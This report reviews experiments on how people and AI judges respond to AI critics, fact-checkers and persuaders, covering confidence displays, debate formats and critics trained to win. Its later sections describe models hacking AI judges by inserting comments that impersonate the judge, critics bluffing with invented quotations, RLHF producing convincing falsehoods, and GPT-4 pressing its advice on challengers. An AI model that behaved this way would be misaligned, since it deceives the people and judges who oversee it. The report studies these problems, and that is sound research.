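If judges know when they are likely to be right, an organisation could act on their confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Carro and colleagues tested this with verdicts given after a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Keeping only those with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74.0%. A cut-off of 85 raised it to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

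That is about 60 verdicts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-80s. The verdicts left out were right about 56% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. A confidence rating therefore helps decide which cases need a second look, but it isn't a reliable probability, since people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were still wrong a quarter of the time.

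The filter also depends on how the judge became confident. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, twice the increase seen after debates. A persuasive but wrong critique can push a judge's confidence over the cut-off, and the filter would then let the false alarm through. Carro and colleagues report the filter's results only for judges who had heard both sides.

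Judges' confidence before any advice may show which of them most need to hear an opponent. Among judges of the COVID-19 claims who began with the right answer but little confidence in it, 41% abandoned it after hearing a lone consultant, compared with 12% after a debate. Judges who began with the right answer and strong confidence abandoned it less often after hearing a lone consultant, but 27% still did so, compared with 13% after a debate.

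## Experiments that vary what the assistant shows: verdict, reasons, confidence or evidence

An organisation can choose how much of an AI critic's output its reviewers see. It could show them only the verdict, or add the reasons, a confidence figure and the passages the critic relied on. It could also hide the verdict and show only the passages.

Most experiments that compare these options use fact-checking, in which an AI labels a statement as accurate or inaccurate. If the AI labels an accurate statement as inaccurate, that label is in effect a wrong critique, and a person who agrees with it raises a false alarm.

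### Ten versions of one fact-checker

The most thorough comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters decided by majority whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

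The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences, where a human judge has the most to add.

The experiment compared ten groups of about 72 people each, and everyone could also do their own research online. One group had no help from the AI. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected, which software had checked against the websites. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasons, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two opposing cases. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

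The table shows how often people were right in six of the ten groups. The figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the averages and regression results that Jain and colleagues report.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | – | about 53% | – |
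| Quotations, reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | – |
| Two opposing cases | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

A verdict with reasons made people about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Quotations without a verdict helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help to significantly raise overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Search results alone made no clear difference.

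The study made nine comparisons against the unaided group, so there was roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong even if nothing worked. People also spent much longer on each sentence when they had quotations to read, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

"Wrong" here describes only the AI's final verdict, which it may have drawn from accurate and relevant quotations. The experiment therefore shows that hiding a bad conclusion protects people, but not that they can resist badly chosen evidence, such as the selective quotations that misled judges in the hidden-text experiments. Jain and colleagues also don't separate accurate sentences from inaccurate ones in their results, so we can't tell how many of the errors were false alarms.

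### Better-paid and more practised people

People might follow a wrong verdict because checking it isn't worth the effort. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some people double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without help, people offered the bonus were more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% for people not offered it). But a verdict with reasons still misled them, and the estimated drop in accuracy was larger than without the bonus.

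Practice didn't protect people either. Jain and colleagues later ran new experiments with the same pool of people, whose unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly. People who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence figure, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than people working alone.

The AI had not changed. It was right only 60% of the time, so as people improved, they had more right answers to lose and less to gain from its advice. A company that tests a critic on new reviewers could therefore find that it helps, and keep using it after it has started to make their judgments worse.

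The harm applies to sentences the AI was unsure about. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with the AI's help did better than people without it, but no better than the AI alone.

### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

An older experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker AI. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Some had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read a short explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time.

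| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations seem as good as the passages and much quicker to use, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanations did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed a problem. Giving people both the passages and the explanation reduced this over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than with the passages alone.

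Whether to show a reasoned verdict or only the evidence depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people scored 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. The two formats would be equally good if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. The same calculation with the figures from Jain and colleagues gives 74%.

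The agreement suggests that a critic whose objections are right nine times out of ten should probably state its objections with reasons, while one that objects to everything should only point to the relevant passages. But the agreement may be partly luck, and people might react differently to a more reliable AI.

These two experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from the reasons and how much from the verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people, who rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's feedback. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others saw the label with an explanation by GPT-3. In both groups, some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

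Wrong labels alone moved people's beliefs about news headlines in the wrong direction. Adding wrong explanations lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. The explanations therefore added more than twice as much error when they were used against something true, as a wrong critique is. This may be partly because belief in true headlines had more room to fall, if people mostly believed them at the start.

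Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, though they hadn't planned this comparison in advance. One possible reason is simply that an honest explanation often agrees with what a person already thinks, which leaves little to change.

Explanations whose reasoning didn't support their conclusion were less persuasive, so people paid some attention to logic. But people who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better at resisting wrong feedback. A logical argument can also rest on a false claim. In the drug trial story, for example, the single ratio in the abstract would be misleading if the survival curves really did cross.

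AI fact-checks can make people doubt true headlines even when no one intends to deceive them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people a language model's checks of political headlines. The model correctly identified most false headlines, but Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, reports that the checks did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones and sometimes reduced their trust in true ones.

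### Showing both sides at once

If a verdict with reasons misleads people, showing them the reasons for the opposite verdict as well might help. Jain and colleagues tried this with a simple form of debate. People saw two full outputs from the fact-checker, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Each output included search results, quotations and reasons, but neither responded to the other.

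Both the harm from wrong verdicts and the benefit from right ones disappeared. People did slightly worse than the unaided group whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant. Overall, they were right 64.9% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw only search results and quotations.

With debate, people didn't know which of the two verdicts the AI favoured, so they had no advice to lean on and could avoid over-reliance fairly easily. Recognising the better case was harder, and they were no better at choosing the right verdict than people who had seen neither case.

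The test put debate at a disadvantage in several ways. Each person in the debate group had to read twice as much text as people in any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many gave up and ignored it. They hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. On these sentences, at least 38% of the AI's usable runs had reached the less common verdict, so its verdicts were close to evenly split, and the two cases may often have been about equally strong. People could also search the web, which removes the advantage that debate had when the text was hidden. The result provides little evidence about debate with replies, in which one side points out a specific error in the other's case.

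Si and colleagues had already found something similar when they showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This reduced over-reliance, but people did no better than with Wikipedia passages. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against it counted proposed missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A careful reader could dismiss that case without knowing any astronomy. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so judges have fewer clues that an argument is wrong.

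A newer study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deceptive behaviour. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, with no debate between the two.

| | Unaided | With two suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
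| GPT-5-mini right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5-mini wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The 17.4-point gain when the AI was right is statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong is not. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and report that people still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But these people did no worse than the unaided group on the questions the AI got wrong, so they did not over-rely in the sense of being harmed by the help. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

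People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. A display that puts a critique above its rebuttal could have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. This worked well for chains of facts that people could look up one at a time, but on the deception questions, none of the final answers was right. A critic can mislead people through its choice of questions, even if it never states a wrong verdict. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

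### A confidence figure beside the verdict

Showing people a confidence figure seems to have done very little to help them tell when to ignore the AI's verdict, based on a fairly direct comparison of groups in Jain and colleagues' study. When people could already see the AI's reasons, adding the figure changed their accuracy from 86% to 84% when the AI was right and from about 45% to about 46% when it was wrong.

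When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, showing a confidence figure with its verdict may have lowered people's accuracy by a few points or not at all. The regression results put accuracy at about 53% for people who saw the verdict and the figure, and between about 53% and 57% for those who saw only the verdict. The first group did significantly worse than unaided people (p = 0.042) and the second did not, but this doesn't show that the figure lowered accuracy.

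People should have doubted the AI's verdicts on these sentences, because its displayed confidence was only between 50% and 62%, and 50% is the lowest possible value when there are two verdicts. The display described such figures as "low", and people were told to read the percentage as the chance that the AI's rating was right. They would have done better to rely on their own judgment, since they were right 67% of the time without help, while the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

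Most people in the main comparison had seen few high confidence figures, so a low one may not have stood out. In the later experiments, people rated sentences from the whole set, for which the AI's confidence was usually high, so a figure near 60% should have been a clear warning. Yet these practised people's accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw the full display, including the confidence figure. Accuracy did not drop significantly among those who saw the same display without the figure, so there is no sign that including it protected people.

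People may not know what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about designs for displaying confidence. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that matched the source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

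Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, comparing answers that came with confidence labels, percentages, cautious or confident wording, or sources against answers with no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That may be reassuring when people soon discover an error, as with a wrong recipe. But a reviewer who rejects a sound paper may never discover the mistake, and so may never correct their first impression.

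### Confident wording

Tone seems to matter more than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
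| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the range is very wide. People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty, as much as on "I'm fairly sure it's". Most critiques assert that a flaw exists, and readers may take that as a sign of confidence even if the critic hasn't assessed how likely it is to be right.

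The contrast with displayed numbers is suggestive, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. People in the fact-checking study could also consult reasons, quotations and the web. Steyvers and colleagues also found that confident wording raised belief. Warren and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which statements such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed trust and reliance, although the effects depended heavily on the exact phrase.

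Cautious wording helps only if the critic hedges more often when it is wrong. If it hedges every critique, reviewers will accept fewer critiques, both right and wrong. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 70% of a critic's objections are right, and it gives every objection a confidence score of 70%. The critic is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a reviewer decide which objections to reject. Scores can help with that only if they tend to be higher for right objections than for wrong ones, a property called *discrimination*. Researchers often measure it as Kumaran did, by how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, with 50% as chance.

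Xu and colleagues found this problem in practice. Across all their tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence discriminated fairly well, at about 80%, but on the questions about deceptive behaviour, discrimination was near 50% for every method of measuring confidence. Adjusting the numbers to match the AI's past accuracy reduced the average calibration error to about five percentage points, but discrimination stayed at about 52%, because this kind of adjustment can't add information that the original numbers didn't contain.

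When an AI's confidence does distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones, it may be more useful for deciding which cases need a person than as information to show that person. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of unaided people for the rest. This was right on 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people had search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

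Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the people with quotations took part later. In the final experiments, where both groups had practice, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it may look slightly better than it is.

Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gain from this approach. Their best combination of people and AI was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference far too small for their study to detect. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

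This suggests that an editor could use a critic's confidence figures to decide which critiques to check independently, without showing the figures to the reviewer. The editor would first need to test whether the critic's wrong critiques get lower figures, using texts of the same kind, including some that are known to be sound.

People may retain some sense of when they are relying on the AI. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, a language model's wrong labels misled people who were judging statements, but they reported lower confidence when relying on the model led them to make mistakes. In the debate and consultancy experiments, however, a persuasive adviser often left judges more confident when they were wrong, so an editor can't rely on low confidence to reveal these mistakes.

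### Questioning the critic

A reviewer who doubts a critique can ask the critic to justify it. Researchers observed similar checking in a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 participants. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the 72 who tried to check GPT-4's suggestions while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

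When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it with more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its effort, but kept its original conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model supplied large amounts of unrequested data, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

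The researchers documented what GPT-4 wrote when people challenged it, but they had no comparison group whose AI did not argue back, so they could not show that the replies caused wrong decisions. Stephen Downes, a blogger who commented on the study, doubts that the business task had a correct answer, and defending a reasonable recommendation is not necessarily a fault. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to a challenge.

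Even so, a longer and more detailed defence is poor evidence that a critique is right, because a model can produce one as easily for a false critique as for a true one. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, asking the AI questions helped some judges, mostly because it contradicted itself. Judges would not get that clue from a critic that defended a wrong critique consistently.

The reviewer of the drug trial would learn more by asking the critic for the survival figures at month six and checking them against the trial's data. An essay on why crossing curves matter wouldn't tell her whether these curves cross. According to Walsh, the researchers likewise advise people to check facts outside the chat. They also recommend having separate AI systems criticise the output and raise counterarguments, but they didn't test whether this helps people make better decisions.

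## Critics made more persuasive, by instruction and by training

GPT-4 defended its advice to the consultants at length, although nobody had asked it to be persuasive. A critic may argue even harder if it is told to use rhetoric, or if its training rewards winning a judge's verdict. Most experiments on instructed rhetoric have used human judges, while most on trained critics have used AI judges, so neither kind directly shows how a trained critic would affect a human judge.

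### Detective debates with one side rewritten

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both sides laid out facts, argued their cases, and then rebutted each other. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate without having read the story, and earned a small bonus for choosing the right side.

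In most of the debates, a model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four rhetorical devices. *Anchoring* meant building the case around the facts in that side's opening. *Fallacies* included misrepresenting the opponent's claim and pretending that only two explanations were possible. *Jargon* meant legal or forensic terms that added no information, and *length* meant more words and detail than the argument needed. The rewritten side was right in about half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth.

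Rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The table shows the estimate for each device.

| Device | Shift towards the rewritten side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own, since fewer than 80 people judged each device, and there is no sign that one device works better than another. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

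The average shift came entirely from second speakers. In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. When the first speaker had the rewritten case, 67% did, so the rhetoric appears not to have helped. When the second speaker had the rewritten case, the first speaker's share fell to 50%. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, though, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

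Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the unaltered and the rewritten debates, as calculated from the published figures. Overall accuracy didn't change because the rhetoric helped the right side about as often as the wrong one. A critic that used rhetoric only against sound texts would help only the wrong side. More surprisingly, judges did no better than guessing even without the rhetoric. The innocent suspects were tempting choices, so judges might have done even worse with no debate, but the experiment didn't test this.

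### Replies that ignored the rhetoric

Every one of these debates included a rebuttal, but the opponents never answered the rewritten speeches, so the result does not show that rebuttals can't protect judges from rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept the opponent's turns word for word, and the model that wrote those turns had worked from a plan of the other side's points without seeing its wording. If the rewritten speech distorted the opponent's claim, the opponent did not object, and if it used forensic terms to make a weak inference sound stronger, nobody restated the inference in plain words.

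The experiment therefore shows that answering an argument's substance doesn't cancel the effect of its style. It leaves open whether a debater who had read the rewritten speech could have exposed the trick. The author of a criticised report would normally see the critique before replying, and could point out any misquotations.

The researchers also filtered the rewritten debates by showing each one to six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise they had the model try again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already persuaded an AI judge, and unfiltered rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But the researchers didn't adapt the speeches to individual judges or train a model to win, and either could make the effect larger.

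Judges were poor at noticing the rhetoric. About 55% reported some bias in the rewritten debates, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 30% identified the rewritten side, and 11% identified both the side and the rhetorical device. Those who identified the side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate (52% against 51%), because the rewritten side was right half the time. The judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

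Experience didn't protect the judges either. Those who already knew a device and those who didn't followed the side that used it equally often, and judges very familiar with detective stories did somewhat worse than those with little familiarity. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet and an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. In that story, 85% of the judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all four stories,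 judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the rewritten case 69% of the time, so attention to evidence may help with a particular puzzle without making judges resistant to rhetoric.

### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any rhetorical device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates the figures were 75% and 32%.

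However, the researchers never swapped the order within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison also reflects how hard the stories were. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy in the two stories where the true side spoke second was 51% and 29%. The story with 29% accuracy may just be a difficult mystery. The six AI judges showed no such advantage for the first speaker. In the unaltered debates, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second.

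If the first speaker's advantage is real, it goes against the worry that judges favour whoever speaks last, since the second speaker had the last word in every one of these debates. It would also put rebuttals at a disadvantage, because a critique always comes before the reply to it. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice, with the order reversed, which would settle the question for debates between two accusers. A critique and its reply can't be reversed this way, but a reviewer could read the author's case for a disputed passage before reading the objection.

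### Persuaders arguing for right and wrong answers

A critic without an opponent has more freedom to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how far people follow a lone persuader who may be right or wrong. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

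Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned one for correct answers. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. A later experiment tested another model, DeepSeek v3, on a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Accuracy working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
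|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude swayed people more than paid human persuaders did, toward both right and wrong answers. When it was wrong, it lowered people's accuracy by about 15 points, so they lost more than a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right. When it was right, it raised their accuracy by about 12 points. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, Claude would help them on balance once it was right more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek, the threshold would be about 68%. Both models are old, and newer ones may persuade better.

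People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way did not change how often people followed that persuader later.

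Catching an AI in an error seems to make people more careful with it. A critic that is wrong in one of every twenty critiques gives people far fewer chances to catch it than a persuader that is wrong on half of all questions, so reviewers may never become suspicious enough to notice the wrong critique.

Claude's messages averaged about 70 words in each chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders. In a statistical analysis, the only feature that clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage was its use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally". The amount of text had a larger estimated effect, but that estimate was much less certain, and hedging made no measurable difference. Confident wording is probably only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek used extreme words even more often but was less persuasive overall.

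### Rewarding a model for convincing the judge

Training can produce persuasive falsehoods without anyone asking for them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early demonstration with human judges. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward outputs that are convincing but factually flawed. Wen and colleagues' models were defending their own answers, but a company would create the same incentive for critiques if it rewarded a critic whenever a human reviewer accepted its objections.

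Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a simple version of the problem, with AI judges and no critic. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them for solutions that an AI judged correct without seeing the right answers. The table shows the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps with four of the judges.

| AI judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
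|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judges, the model ended up almost always wrong, yet it convinced them almost every time. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution by the larger model that contained an ordinary arithmetic error. Every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

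Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less. Wang could not determine how much the ability gap between model and judge also mattered. All the models were tiny by current standards, but size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. After training, judges of about the same size from different developers accepted wrong answers at very different rates.

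Tricks that a model learns against one judge can also work on others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against AI judges that reason before giving a verdict. The models learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses an AI judge. Switching to another AI judge may therefore not expose these tricks.

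### A critic trained to win

A trained critic can fool the judge too, but it may also stop the model it criticises from doing so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, is the most thorough test of this. The team trained one Gemini model to play both a solver and a critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, the critic argued against the answer, and a weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, judged whether the answer was right.

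The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer. If six of them favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, since the method is meant for tasks where nobody knows them.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% during training and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. A solver rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the 2.1-point gain, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

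The solver that trained alone had learned to win with crude tricks. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not develop these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts.

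The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

For a judge looking for flaws, *TP* counts the flawed answers it flags, *TN* the sound answers it passes, *FP* the sound answers it flags and *FN* the flawed answers it misses. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily when the solver trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when there was a critic.

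A stable coefficient doesn't rule out more false alarms, because a fall in missed flaws can offset them. In the earlier example of 100 texts, the coefficient is 0.42 for the judge alone and 0.41 for the judge with the critic who always objects, yet that critic triples the false alarms and lowers the number of correct verdicts. The coefficient suits the team's purpose of keeping the training signal informative, but it isn't enough for assessing a critic meant for reviewers.

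### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic behaved this well only because the team limited the length of its critiques. In preliminary experiments without that limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. It had been right on nearly two thirds of problems at the start of training, so many of the critic's early wins must have been false alarms.

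The team solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, while letting the critic reason privately at any length. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The drawback of a limit is that some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. For example, an objection to how a trial handled patients who dropped out might not fit.

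Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. Later it rarely did, because it got no reward for it. Another set of instructions asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way under both. It pointed out steps that the solver had actually skipped, but it also objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The judge found the skipped steps convincing, but the objections to the wording seldom won a majority of its eight verdicts.

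An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The team tried this in a separate experiment that used the true answers. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

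### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The DeepMind team also tested whether a rebuttal from the solver protects the judge from misleading critiques. In preliminary experiments, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, because it already managed without one. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

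The critic began to bluff this judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, using capital letters for emphasis, and it easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable and the solver became more accurate. Its accuracy almost matched that of a solver trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal, so the reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

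This is better evidence for rebuttals than the detective debates provide, because here the solver could see and answer the critique. An invented quotation is also easy to refute by pointing to the real text. But the solver used persuasive tricks of its own, including bold text, capitals and accusations of misconduct against the critic. The judge did seem to pay more attention to the mathematics after reading the exchange, although the team inferred this from reading transcripts.

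*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a fuller account of the tests in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Those tests involved no training, and rebuttals made little difference. In the model pairings where a critic helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a rebuttal has more to correct when training has taught the critic to bluff and the judge can't check the bluff alone. Elasky and colleagues also measured only verdicts, and say rebuttals might still be useful during training.

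### Critics that learned spurious objections

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Their solver became more accurate too, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the problem got worse as training continued.

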